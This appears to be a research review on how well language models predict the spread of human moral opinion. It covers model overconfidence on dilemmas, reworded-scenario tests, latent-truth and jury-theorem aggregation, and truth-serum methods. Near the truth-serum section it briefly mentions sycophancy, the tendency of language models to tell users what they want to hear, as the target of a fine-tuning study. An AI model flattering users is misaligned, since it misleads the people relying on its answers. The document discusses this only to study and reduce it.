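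The researchers tried a sixth method, demographic personas, only with Llama. They described 16,000 real participants to the model, 500 per country, by sex, age, country, education, employment, religion and whether they lived in a city or the countryside. The model then answered each question as each of them would. Personas came closer to the overall distribution than repeated sampling did, but not as close as asking the model for the shares.

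Llama's answers were a poor guide to individuals, with a correlation of 0.28 with the real participants' answers. Even that may overstate what the personas added, because a model that ignored the demographics and guessed the usual answer to each question could also get a positive correlation. But no forecaster could do very well with so little information. Two women of the same age, religion and education in the same country can disagree about whether mothers of young children should work, with nothing in their profiles to predict it.

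### Firm verdicts on divided cases

Other studies have looked only at what models choose, and found that models show far more certainty than people do. Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on moral dilemmas and gave 20 of the ambiguous ones to 132 people. For each dilemma, they classed people and each model as mostly favouring breaking a moral rule if more than 60% of answers were for breaking it, as mostly favouring keeping it if fewer than 40% were, and as divided otherwise.

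GPT-4o-mini agreed with people most often, on 13 of the 20 dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 10 and GPT-5.1 on 9. On 60% of the dilemmas, at least 30% of people's answers were the less common one. The GPT and Claude 4.5 models were that divided on at most 20% of the dilemmas.

The logarithmic score, where lower is better, penalises this certainty heavily. A forecast of 50% on every dilemma would score 0.69, and none of the 22 models did as well. GPT-4o-mini scored 2.80, despite having the best agreement with people, and GPT-5.1 scored 3.44. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, had the best score, 0.74. It agreed with people on only six dilemmas but made much less certain forecasts. The largest scores may depend partly on how the researchers handled probabilities of zero.

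Sauter and Schirmer also tested whether models' choices shift with the details of a story as people's do. In one dilemma, the only way to save some hostages is to kill a gang leader. In separate versions, the researchers added a sentence about the further deaths this would prevent, described the hostages' screams, or made the hostages the reader's own family. People's choices shifted most when the victims were close to them, making them 12 percentage points more willing to break the rule, and least when the story spelled out the good consequences (8 points). For most models, the consequences had the largest effect. GPT-5.1's shifts were almost unrelated to people's, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.11, although 20 dilemmas are too few to measure this precisely.

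*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) compares people with five models and reports that models could judge whistleblowers' characters much as people did while attributing different motives to them. A model that matches people's average judgment may therefore fail to predict how opinion will change when a story makes the motive clearer.

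The other main evidence of excessive certainty concerns organ transplants. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked nine models which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, three versions of Gemini (1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro), DeepSeek-V3 and R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers compared the models' choices with those of people in earlier studies. Those people had no specified medical training, according to a university news article also titled *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026). The team presented the study in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

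In the first test, the patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. People chose the less popular patient in 17.3% of their answers, while the models did so in between 0.2% (Llama) and 6.2% (Claude) of theirs. In another test, both DeepSeek models always gave the kidney to the younger patient, regardless of the patients' other traits. People usually did too, but some chose the older patient when the younger one drank heavily and had a history of cancer. A model that follows one rule without exception will give the same answer every time, even where people hesitate.

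The models agreed with people when one patient was better placed in every respect. On cases that earlier researchers had designed to be controversial, most models often chose the patient that most people had rejected. Making the models' answers more random would not correct this, because the models and people weighed the patients' circumstances differently.

Dickerson and colleagues then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it regularly, while most models almost never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models, but still much less than people. Rewording the option, for example as "Both patients deserve the kidney", made little difference overall.

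How often people choose to flip a coin doesn't measure how much they disagree. Opinion would be unanimous if everyone chose the coin, and it would be divided, with nobody undecided, if half firmly chose each patient. People can also flip a coin for reasons other than doubt. Hadi Hosseini, who led the study, told Fetzer that they may not want to take responsibility for the choice. The models' reluctance to use the coin is therefore weak evidence of whether they could predict how often people would use it.

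The researchers also trained four smaller open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. The best of them, Qwen-3-14B, predicted 58% of individual choices before training and 77% after. The trained models began to flip coins, but in more than 60% of those cases the person had chosen a patient. They also missed more than 75% of the cases where people did flip a coin. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that the models hadn't learned when indecision is appropriate.

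These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose that in every case, a random quarter of people choose the coin. A model that also chose it a quarter of the time would match the population exactly. Yet the person would have picked a patient in 75% of the cases where the model chose the coin, and the model would miss 75% of people's coin flips. A fairer test would be to ask the model what share of people would choose the coin in each case, then score its estimate against many people's answers.

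### Why firm verdicts and good forecasts can coexist

When a model is asked "Is the silence acceptable?" repeatedly, how often it gives each reply depends on the probability it assigns to that reply. These probabilities need not match the shares of people who hold each view. If training has taught the model to prefer one reply, it may give that reply 99% of the time.

A model can give the whole distribution in a single answer if the researcher asks, "What share of readers would call the silence acceptable?" A model that answers "70%" every time is as consistent as one that answers "acceptable" every time, but consistency doesn't make a forecast less accurate, as it does an estimate from repeated sampling. A poor score for the model's verdicts therefore doesn't show that it can't predict the disagreement, because the researcher never asked it to.

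Dillion and colleagues asked the same models for both verdicts and forecasts on the same scenarios, so their study is the best evidence that firm verdicts and good forecasts coexist. Neither the context study nor the kidney study asked for forecasts, so their results don't conflict with the better forecasts in the table. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes models showing the same certainty about the Moral Machine's car-crash dilemmas. It cites a 2024 study by Takemoto in which larger models shared people's overall preferences but expressed them almost without exception, while people's preferences were more graded.

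These results also make it more realistic for a model to tell every user how people disagree, since that requires predicting the disagreement accurately.

It is unclear whether newer models' own answers are becoming less human. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports a large study in which the training that turns language models into assistants made them worse at imitating people, more so with each generation. But on the moral scenarios, the distance between OpenAI models' own ratings and human opinion fell slightly, from 0.65 for GPT-3.5 to 0.54 for GPT-5. The distance for stated shares fell much further, from 0.47 to 0.27. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and the other studies' newest models are also from that year, so these figures may not describe the models people use at the end of 2026.

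### Knowing which questions divide people

A forecaster also needs to know which questions are divisive. Dillion and colleagues asked three models to estimate the standard deviation of people's ratings for each scenario. The estimates' correlation with the true figure was 0.32 for GPT-3.5, 0.35 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.53 for GPT-5. Asking the models to rate disagreement from 1 to 7 gave correlations of 0.44, 0.41 and 0.49, respectively.

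These results are moderate. GPT-5's estimates account for about 28% of the variation between scenarios, though even a perfect forecaster would fall short of 100% because the human figures are noisy. The results are still more encouraging than those of Bisharat and colleagues on cyberbullying, where the spread of a classifier's probabilities identified contested comments barely better than chance. Asking a model about disagreement may be a better way to gauge it than measuring the model's uncertainty about its own answer.

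Some disagreement may be hard to predict from the text. Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, studied people's judgments of which moral values a tweet, a Reddit post or an argument expressed. Features of the text, such as its complexity and emotional tone, explained between 3% and 18% of the variation in disagreement, depending on the dataset. The rest could come from differences between readers or from unmeasured features of the text. A RoBERTa model they trained on soft labels matched the human distributions better than models trained on majority labels and better than Flan-T5, a general-purpose language model. Judging what a text expresses, as people did in this study, is easier to separate from one's own morals than judging whether an act is right.

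The models were much worse at recognising their own errors. Dillion and colleagues asked them how confident they were in each rating, then compared that confidence with how divided people were about the scenario and how far the rating was from the human average. If confidence were a good guide to both, higher confidence would go with less disagreement and smaller errors, so both correlations would be clearly negative.

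| Model | Correlation of confidence with human disagreement | Correlation of confidence with the model's error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −0.22 | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.32 | +0.20 |
| GPT-5 | −0.44 | −0.02 |

GPT-5 was less confident where people disagreed, but its confidence did not predict how far its rating would be from theirs. GPT-4o-mini's errors were larger when it was more confident.

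The last column is an imperfect test because the prompt asked for confidence in the model's own moral rating rather than in a forecast of opinion.

The international survey avoids this problem because the researchers asked the models to estimate the average answer and then state their confidence in the estimate. Across questions and countries, Llama's confidence was weakly related to its accuracy (a correlation of −0.22 with error), and GPT-4.1's was almost unrelated (−0.04). When the researchers combined the countries, GPT-4.1 tended to be further off on the questions where it was more confident (+0.35). A developer therefore has better reason to show users a model's estimate of how divided people are than to show its confidence in that estimate.

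### The dispute over reworded scenarios

A model might forecast opinion well on familiar cases by drawing on what people have written about them, but fail on new ones. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* that this does happen. They reason that because models learn from sequences of words, there is no reason to expect a humanlike response to a sentence that resembles a familiar one but means something different.

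To test this, they took 30 scenarios on which earlier models had matched people closely and changed a few words in each. They had 374 Americans rate either the original or the reworded versions. They also collected ratings from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, a version of Llama trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments. The table shows average ratings for five of the 30 pairs, on the scale from −4 to +4.

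| Change in the scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release "wrongfully" convicted prisoners becomes "rightfully" | 2.60 to −1.35 | 3.86 to 3.81 |
| Paying debts before buying things for oneself becomes before buying food for one's children | 2.56 to −0.32 | 3.70 to 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats becomes to kill rats | −2.78 to 1.24 | −3.96 to −1.59 |
| Rescuing an injured kitten from a tree becomes rescuing a tree from an injured kitten | 3.05 to 0.80 | 3.78 to 3.61 |
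| Closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour becomes on an elderly mosquito | −2.36 to 1.22 | −3.47 to −3.28 |

Rewording the scenarios moved people's ratings by an average of 2.20 points, GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42 and Centaur's by 1.25. The correlations between people's ratings and those of the four models fell from 0.97–0.99 on the original scenarios to 0.46–0.64 on the reworded ones. Schröder and colleagues conclude that researchers should check a model against people again for every new use.

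Dillion and colleagues blame much of the drop on the scenarios. The correct human judgment of rescuing a tree from a kitten is unclear, and people's ratings of such scenarios may be close to arbitrary. People found the reworded scenarios more confusing than the originals, with average confusion ratings of 2.70 and 1.45. Ratings of the reworded scenarios also varied more from person to person.

On their own 72 rewritten scenarios, which people found much clearer (1.58), the answers of the four models they tested still correlated with average opinion at 0.89 to 0.95. The models' errors were only 0.08 points larger than on the originals, a difference that could easily be chance. This is good evidence that changing the meaning of a familiar scenario doesn't on its own make a model fail to predict average opinion.

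Their reanalysis of the disputed items is less decisive. The models' errors were 1.08 points larger on the reworded items than on the originals. Adjusting for how confusing people found the items reduced the gap to 0.63, a statistically significant difference. Also adjusting for the variation in people's ratings reduced it to 0.44, which was no longer significant. But with only 30 pairs, the uncertainty range for that last figure is −0.21 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with no remaining gap and with one as large as the original.

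The second adjustment is also questionable. People's ratings can vary because an item is confusing or because they understand it and disagree. Adjusting for variation removes some of both effects, but a good forecaster should be able to handle disagreement. Dillion and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't rule out that models do worse on harder cases.

Confusing wording doesn't explain some of the failures. GPT-4o-mini rated the "rightfully convicted" and "wrongfully convicted" campaigns almost the same, even though the difference between them is clear. The mosquito item is a worse test because a person has to decide whether the sentence is a joke. Both sides could settle more of the dispute by repeating the comparison with newer models, using only the items that nearly everyone finds clear.

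On the 72 rewritten scenarios, GPT-5's forecasts of the spread of human opinion had a total variation distance of 0.31 from the actual spread, which implies about 0.23 on the original scenarios. The forecasts were less accurate on the rewritten scenarios, but they were still much closer to human opinion than the model's own repeated ratings, which had a distance of 0.53.

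## When is the spread of opinion evidence of what is right?

A majority's opinion on a moral question might be evidence of what is right even though majorities can be wrong, as most Americans were about interracial marriage in 1958. Doctors sometimes agree on a wrong diagnosis too, but a patient who hears the same diagnosis from nine of them would be foolish to ignore it. Moral verdicts could work the same way if the people who give them are usually right and don't all make the same mistakes.

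A forecaster tries to predict the 70/30 vote on the millionaire's silence. A latent-truth model instead treats the vote as 100 noisy signals of one hidden correct answer, so either the 70 or the 30 are mistaken. The model uses the soft label of 0.7 only as input, and outputs the probability that the silence really is acceptable, which could be close to 0 or 1 even though the vote was divided.

### Estimating a hidden answer from votes

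The statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the standard latent-truth model in 1979. It estimates how often each person errs without using an answer key, provided that people have judged many of the same cases. It has four steps:

1. Guess the correct answer to every case, usually from the majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct for the moment, and count how often each person gave each answer. This produces a "confusion matrix" for each person. One reader's might show that she approves of 90% of acceptable acts but objects to only 60% of unacceptable ones.
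3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer to each case, so that reliable people count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, use a version of this method on moral texts. In the third step, the probability that answer k is correct is proportional to

πₖ × θ₁ × θ₂ × … × θⱼ,

where πₖ is how common answer k is across all the cases, and each θ is the chance that one person would have voted as they did if k were correct.

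For example, suppose three readers judge the millionaire's silence, and "acceptable" and "unacceptable" are each correct equally often overall. One reader is right 90% of the time and calls it unacceptable. The other two are right 60% of the time and call it acceptable. If "acceptable" is correct, the chance of these votes is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. If "unacceptable" is correct, it is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, which is four times as high. Under the model, "unacceptable" therefore has an 80% chance of being correct, even though two of the three readers chose "acceptable".

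This is sensible if the first reader really is more reliable. But the only sign of reliability in the data is agreement with other people. A reader who repeatedly saw moral truths that most others missed would look careless, and the model would discount her votes.

The votes also can't show whether people are usually right or usually wrong. If a researcher swaps the right and wrong answers in every case and assumes that everyone is usually mistaken, the model fits the votes just as well. Skorski and Landowska avoid this problem by assuming at the start that annotators are right more often than wrong. With two possible answers, their settings mean that the model initially expects each annotator to be right 80% of the time. The data can outweigh this expectation, but the method still needs an assumption of this kind. People who doubt that popular opinion tracks moral truth would reject that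 assumption.

### Scoring language models as extra annotators

Skorski and Landowska applied the method to about 106,000 tweets, news extracts and Reddit comments. Nearly 700 people had marked which of five moral concerns each text expressed: care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity. The researchers added each language model as one more annotator, estimated the hidden answers, and scored both the people and the models against those estimates.

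Their score is balanced accuracy, the average of how often an annotator marks a concern that is present and how often they leave an absent one unmarked. The table gives the range across the five concerns.

| Texts | Human annotations per text | Average person | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 3.8 | 67–75% | 78–90% | 78–85% | 76–87% |
| News extracts | 1.3 | 62–64% | 72–88% | 75–88% | 82–89% |
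| Reddit comments | 3.4 | 69–76% | 80–91% | 73–90% | 72–89% |

Skorski and Landowska conclude that the models typically rank among the top quarter of human annotators. The main difference was that people missed more of the concerns that the method inferred were present, on average 52.7% compared with 19.4% for the models. However, the models raised more false alarms (16.1%, compared with 10.1% for people).

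These results are partly circular, because each model's answers helped determine the hidden answers that the researchers scored it against. On the news extracts, which had only 1.3 human annotations per text, the model supplied over 40% of the votes. The high human miss rate could mean that people overlooked moral content, or that they had a stricter idea of what counts as expressing a concern. The writer of one post asked whether the French president should "dispose of the Algerian dictator". No human annotator marked any moral concern in the post, while Claude marked care, fairness and authority. An independent expert who reviewed a selection of such posts agreed with the models on most of them, which is some evidence that people overlooked moral content.

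Even a perfect score would not show that a model's moral judgments are right, because the annotators labelled the moral values a text expresses. A reader can recognise that "marriage is sacred" appeals to sanctity without agreeing with it. A hidden correct answer is therefore more plausible for these labels than for judgments of the millionaire's silence.

In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply a latent-truth model to moral verdicts. They gave several language models summaries of 42,501 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole and had them score how acceptable each act was, from 0 to 1, under five moral theories. Their method assumes that each act is either acceptable or unacceptable under each theory. It alternates between estimating those hidden answers and estimating how each model tends to score acceptable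 and unacceptable acts.

Yuan and colleagues say they seek coherence between models rather than moral correctness, since such dilemmas rarely have an objectively correct answer. Their formula still contains a "true" answer, however. When a model departs too far from the consensus on a theory, they adjust how it represents that theory to bring it closer. They would do this to a model that understood utilitarianism better than the rest as well as to one that misunderstood it.

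### Condorcet's jury theorem

How much a crowd's verdict is worth depends on how reliable its members are and how independently they err. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the simplest case in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out his assumptions. One of two answers is correct, every voter has the same chance p of choosing it, p is above one half, and one voter's success makes no difference to another's. With an odd number of voters n, the majority is then right with probability

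Σ (n choose h) × pʰ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ,

where the sum covers every number of correct votes h greater than n/2. This probability rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty.

| Voters | Each right 40% of the time | Each right 51% of the time | Each right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 51% | 60% |
| 11 | 25% | 53% | 75% |
| 101 | 2% | 58% | 98% |
| 1,001 | almost 0% | 74% | almost 100% |

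With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. A larger crowd magnifies whatever tendency its members have. Random guessing would be right half the time, so something must be biasing people who do worse toward the wrong answer, such as a prejudice or an interest in the outcome.

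### What a 70/30 vote would imply

Condorcet's theorem gives the chance that a future vote will come out right. A researcher who already has the 70/30 result needs the chance that this particular majority is right, which List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, derives from the same assumptions. Each vote for "acceptable" multiplies the odds that the silence is acceptable by p/(1 − p), and each vote against divides them by the same amount. Opposing votes cancel in pairs, so only the margin m between the two sides matters:

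odds after the vote = odds before the vote × (p/(1 − p))ᵐ.

If each reader is right 60% of the time, each vote in the margin multiplies the odds that the majority is right by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A 70/30 split has a margin of 40 votes, which multiplies the odds by 1.5⁴⁰, or about 11 million. Someone who started with even odds should put the odds that the silence is acceptable at 11 million to one. Even someone who started 99% sure that it was wrong should end up more than 99.99% sure that it is acceptable.

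Even someone who treats votes as evidence should therefore not read a 70% share as a moral credence of 0.7. If only ten readers had voted, 7 to 3, the share would be the same, but the odds that the majority is right would be about five to one. List compares a jury that votes 12 to 0 with one that votes 507 to 493. Under Condorcet's assumptions, the second vote is stronger evidence because its margin is 14 rather than 12.

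Nobody should be that confident about the millionaire, so at least one of the assumptions must be badly wrong. The odds depend heavily on the 60% figure. The same vote gives odds of only five to one for the majority if readers are right 51% of the time, and 11 million to one against it if they are right 40% of the time.

Romeijn and Atkinson, in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, treat p, the probability that a juror is right, as unknown and estimate it from the vote itself. The size of the jury then matters as well as the margin. But the vote can't be used to tell whether p is above or below one half. If 70% of people judge an act acceptable, the result fits equally well with the act being acceptable and people being right 70% of the time, or with it being unacceptable and people being right 30% of the time. Reasons to trust the majority therefore have to come from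 outside the vote.

List also shows that the margin loses its special role if people are better at recognising one answer than the other. Lenient readers might approve of 90% of acceptable acts but condemn only 55% of unacceptable ones, so they are right more often than not in both cases. Yet if 70 of 100 such readers approve of the silence, the odds are about 14 to one that it is *unacceptable*, because an acceptable act would usually have won about 90 approvals and an unacceptable one about 45. The forum's readers may be lenient, since most of their verdicts favour the poster. To treat votes as evidence, a researcher therefore needs to know how people vote on each kind of act, which requires a set of acts already known to be acceptable or unacceptable.

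### Voters who share their mistakes

The assumption of independence is also unrealistic. People who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake because something has influenced them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these influences common causes, and notes that even a secret ballot doesn't remove them. A hundred readers who grew up with the same ideas about money and marriage may repeat them. A hundred landlords who call a steep rent increase fair have the same interest in saying so. If the millionaire's post leaves out an important fact, it misleads everyone who reads it.

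Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures the loss with a formula from survey statistics. If n voters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the group contains about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent voters. The table applies this to the 70/30 vote, assuming that each reader is right 60% of the time. The odds are rough, because they come from scaling the margin down in proportion.

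| Average correlation between readers' errors | Independent votes that 100 readers are worth | Odds that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 11 million to 1 |
| 0.05 | 17 | 15 to 1 |
| 0.10 | 9 | 4 to 1 |
| 0.39 | 2.5 | 1.5 to 1 |

Even a small correlation ρ between readers' judgments removes nearly all of the apparent certainty. Adding readers hardly helps, because the effective number of independent votes can never exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.10, a million readers provide no more evidence than ten independent ones.

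The 0.39 comes from Kohli's study of nine language models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model (71.8%) and far below the figure of about 94% from Kohli's simulation of independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

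The Dawid–Skene method was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a simple majority vote. It treats agreement as a sign of reliability, so a shared error can count as confirmation. Kohli's tasks didn't involve moral questions, but the result is a reason to be cautious about inferring moral answers from a panel of language models, as Yuan and colleagues do.

The correlation formula treats shared influences as a general loss of information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more exact approach, which separates questions where those influences help from questions where they mislead. If a common upbringing gives each person a 60% chance of being right on four questions in five, and a 40% chance on the fifth, the majority of a very large crowd will be right on 80% of questions and wrong on the rest. No majority, however large, could then justify odds of more than four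 to one that it is right. Being surer would require knowing whether the question was one of the misleading ones.

Discussion makes people less independent, but it can also make each of them more reliable. A commenter who reads earlier replies on the forum may copy a popular mistake, or may learn that she has overlooked the partner's point of view. Scientific American's *Hive Mind* reports that some researchers have found crowds perform worse when their members communicate, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the view that discussion usually improves people's judgments. Comparing votes from before and after a discussion would show whether people had changed their minds, but not whether their judgments had improved.

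### The Bayesian truth serum

The discussion so far treats disagreement as error. Dražen Prelec, a researcher at MIT, told Scientific American that it can instead arise because some evidence is widely known while other evidence is known only to small groups. A minority might then be right because it knows something the majority doesn't. Prelec has developed two methods to look for such cases, both of which involve asking each person what they think and how they expect other people to answer.

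The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec published in 2004, is a way of scoring survey answers that nobody can check. Part of each person's score depends on how accurately they predict the vote. The other part depends on their own answer, and equals

ln(actual share giving that answer ÷ average predicted share),

where the average is geometric. If 30% of readers call the silence unacceptable and everyone predicted 20%, each reader who gave that answer earns ln(0.30/0.20), or 0.41. The readers who called it acceptable earn ln(0.70/0.80), or −0.13.

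This score is meant to reward honesty. People tend to treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think, so someone who objects to the silence will usually expect more objectors than other people do. She should therefore expect her honest answer to be more common than predicted, and to earn a better score than a false one. Prelec proved that honesty is the best strategy in a very large group if everyone else answers honestly and reasons well about the evidence. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy* is one recent attempt to use the method on language models.

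*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) describes using truth-serum scores for groups of 64 responses to train models against sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. According to its appendix, honesty is also the best strategy in large enough finite groups, but the necessary size depends on people's prior beliefs, which the scoring system doesn't have access to.

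*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) presents the method as a tool for questions about private matters such as opinions and tastes, and tests it mainly on questions about whether people recognise things. Although honest answers can still be mistaken, the method could help researchers running a moral survey collect sincere verdicts, which they would need before treating the verdicts as evidence.

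### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use the same two questions to find the correct answer by choosing whichever answer is more popular than people predicted.

The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because Philadelphia is a large and famous city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they also expect most people to say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is therefore higher than its actual share of the vote, so the correct answer, "no", is the surprisingly popular one.

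Prelec and colleagues also show why votes and confidence aren't enough. The table gives the results for two imaginary groups of ideal reasoners. One group answers the Philadelphia question, and the other is asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Actual "yes" vote | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "yes" voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "no" voters | 83% | 83% |
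| "Yes" vote that "yes" voters predict | 86% | 50% |
| "Yes" vote that "no" voters predict | 71% | 25% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The two questions have identical votes and confidence levels but opposite correct answers, so no rule that uses only those figures could get both right. The same limit applies to a 70/30 vote on the millionaire, even if every reader also reports how sure they are.

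In tests on 490 questions, the surprisingly popular method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was largest for state capitals (48%) and smaller for general knowledge (14%). The other tests asked dermatologists whether skin lesions were malignant, and asked art professionals and students to estimate the prices of artworks. The art test shows how a vote can count the same evidence many times, since everyone knew that expensive works are rare and so tended to guess low. The average professional had a 30% chance of recognising a $100,000 work as expensive, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular method lowered the share of votes needed for an "expensive" verdict from 50% to about 25%.

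The researchers could look up the answer to each of these questions: an official capital, a biopsy result or a market price. Prelec and colleagues point out that their method can also handle claims that nobody can verify, such as what would have happened if a government had chosen a different policy. Researchers can therefore run the method on moral questions, but they can't learn how often it gets them right. Moral questions on which nearly everyone agrees, such as whether torture for fun is wrong, can't test a method for overruling the majority, because the majority already gets them right.

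The method may also fail when people misjudge how common a view is. If 70% of readers accept the millionaire's silence, but the average prediction was that 80% would, the method selects "unacceptable". This makes sense if the objectors understand something about secrecy that the others have missed. But people may have overestimated how many would approve, perhaps because those who approve are louder. A fringe view can win in the same way. If 2% of people see nothing wrong with cheating the elderly, and the average prediction is 1%, that view is surprisingly popular.

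Prelec and colleagues' guarantee excludes these mistakes because it applies to people who reason perfectly and know how votes would divide under each possible answer. Even then, the method finds only the answer that the available evidence best supports. Applying it to the millionaire means assuming that readers know how many people would object if the silence were really wrong, and it is hard to see where they would have learned that.

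The researchers' simulations offer some support for the more familiar idea that larger majorities deserve more trust. When chance determined how misleading each question was, majorities of 90% were right about 90% of the time, while majorities of 55% did little better than a coin toss. At those two levels, the vote share was a fair guide to the probability of being right. But this result depends on the simulations' mix of easy and misleading questions, and nobody knows the mix for moral questions.

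### Moral disagreement and deference

All of these methods assume that there is a correct answer for people to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this assumption is controversial for moral judgments but doesn't require moral realism. A standard that a society constructed for itself would be enough, as long as it existed before the vote.

Philosophers have also used disagreement as evidence against moral facts. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that moral codes differ mainly because people live differently. In his example, people approve of monogamy because they live in monogamous societies, rather than the reverse. If he is right, a vote on monogamy shows how the voters live, and another million votes from the same society would add no evidence about whether monogamy is right. Moral realists usually reply that people also disagree about questions that plainly have factual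 answers, and that ignorance, self-interest and the difficulty of the questions can explain much moral disagreement. On this view, moral questions can still have correct answers, but many people's votes on them are unreliable.

Someone who accepts that there are correct answers still has to decide how far to defer to other people. One of the 30 objectors might think that the other 99 readers are as well informed and careful as she is. Adam Elga argued in 2007 that a person should give such people's opinions as much weight as her own. On that view, learning that 70 of 100 readers disagree with her should make her less confident. But Elga also argued that the rule applies less to disputes like the one over abortion, because people on opposite sides tend to disagree about many related moral questions too, so neither side has reason to regard the other as equally reliable. Similarly, an objector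 who thinks most of the forum is confused about honesty in general has less reason to defer to it about the millionaire.

Alison Hills and David Enoch disagree about whether deferring to others is a good way to make moral decisions. Hills argues that someone who takes a moral conclusion on trust may do the right thing without understanding why it is right, and that this understanding matters. Enoch replies that a wrong decision can hurt other people, so refusing to defer to someone who is more likely to be right exposes those people to unnecessary risk. Both arguments could apply to a chatbot's users. A user who reads that 70% of people would approve of an action has learned little about why, but someone about to make a cruel decision might be stopped by learning that 95% would condemn it.

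Enoch's argument works only when there is good reason to think the other person, or the crowd, is more reliable. In *Voting in Search of the Public Good*, Hawthorne argues that voting can at least sometimes identify which policy would best serve the public. An alternative is to give the wisest people more weight, as the Dawid–Skene method is meant to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection from David Estlund, who accepts that some people have better political judgment but argues that nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt. The people left out could then fairly object to being ruled by the rest. A researcher who gives some readers' moral votes less weight owes them a similar justification, and their frequent disagreement with other readers is a weak one.

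### Disagreement over facts, values and the question itself

How much a split reveals about right and wrong also depends on why people disagree. Some of the 30 objectors may have assumed that the millionaire's partner is struggling to pay the rent, while the people who approve assumed that the couple live comfortably. The two sides would then disagree about the facts but might hold exactly the same values. The facts still affect which verdict is correct, because secrecy may be fine if the couple live comfortably and cruel if the partner is struggling. Finding out who pays the rent would settle the disagreement. If nobody can find out, a vote may be useful evidence, since people have a track record on factual questions that others can check.

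Other readers may know all the facts and still disagree about whether privacy matters more than openness. Only this disagreement over values bears directly on the moral question, because it remains when everyone is judging the same act. The case for trusting the majority is also weakest here, because a person's record on factual questions is little evidence of whether they weigh privacy correctly, and no one has an agreed record of being right about values.

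A third group may have misread the question. Asked whether the silence is "acceptable", some readers will consider whether it is morally permissible, others whether it is wise, and a few may misread the story or click the wrong button. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about presidential elections, where voters may be judging who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. Votes on a different question aren't evidence about the intended one. Latent-truth models can handle random slips, which tend to cancel out, but they handle a consistent misreading badly, because they treat the people who share it as unreliable if they are few and as correct if they are the majority.

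Sorting the votes can change the result considerably. Of the 30 objectors, ten might have assumed that the partner was struggling with the rent, and five might have been judging whether secrecy was wise. If the ten approve once they learn that the couple live comfortably, and the researcher excludes the five, the vote becomes 80 to 15, or 84% approval. The researcher would have to check the 70 approving readers just as carefully, and some of them might turn out to object.

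Few datasets allow this, because most record readers' verdicts but not their assumptions. Researchers could ask each reader what they took the facts to be, how they understood the question, and whether a different fact would change their verdict. The answers would separate the three kinds of disagreement, but they wouldn't show which side was right about privacy and openness.
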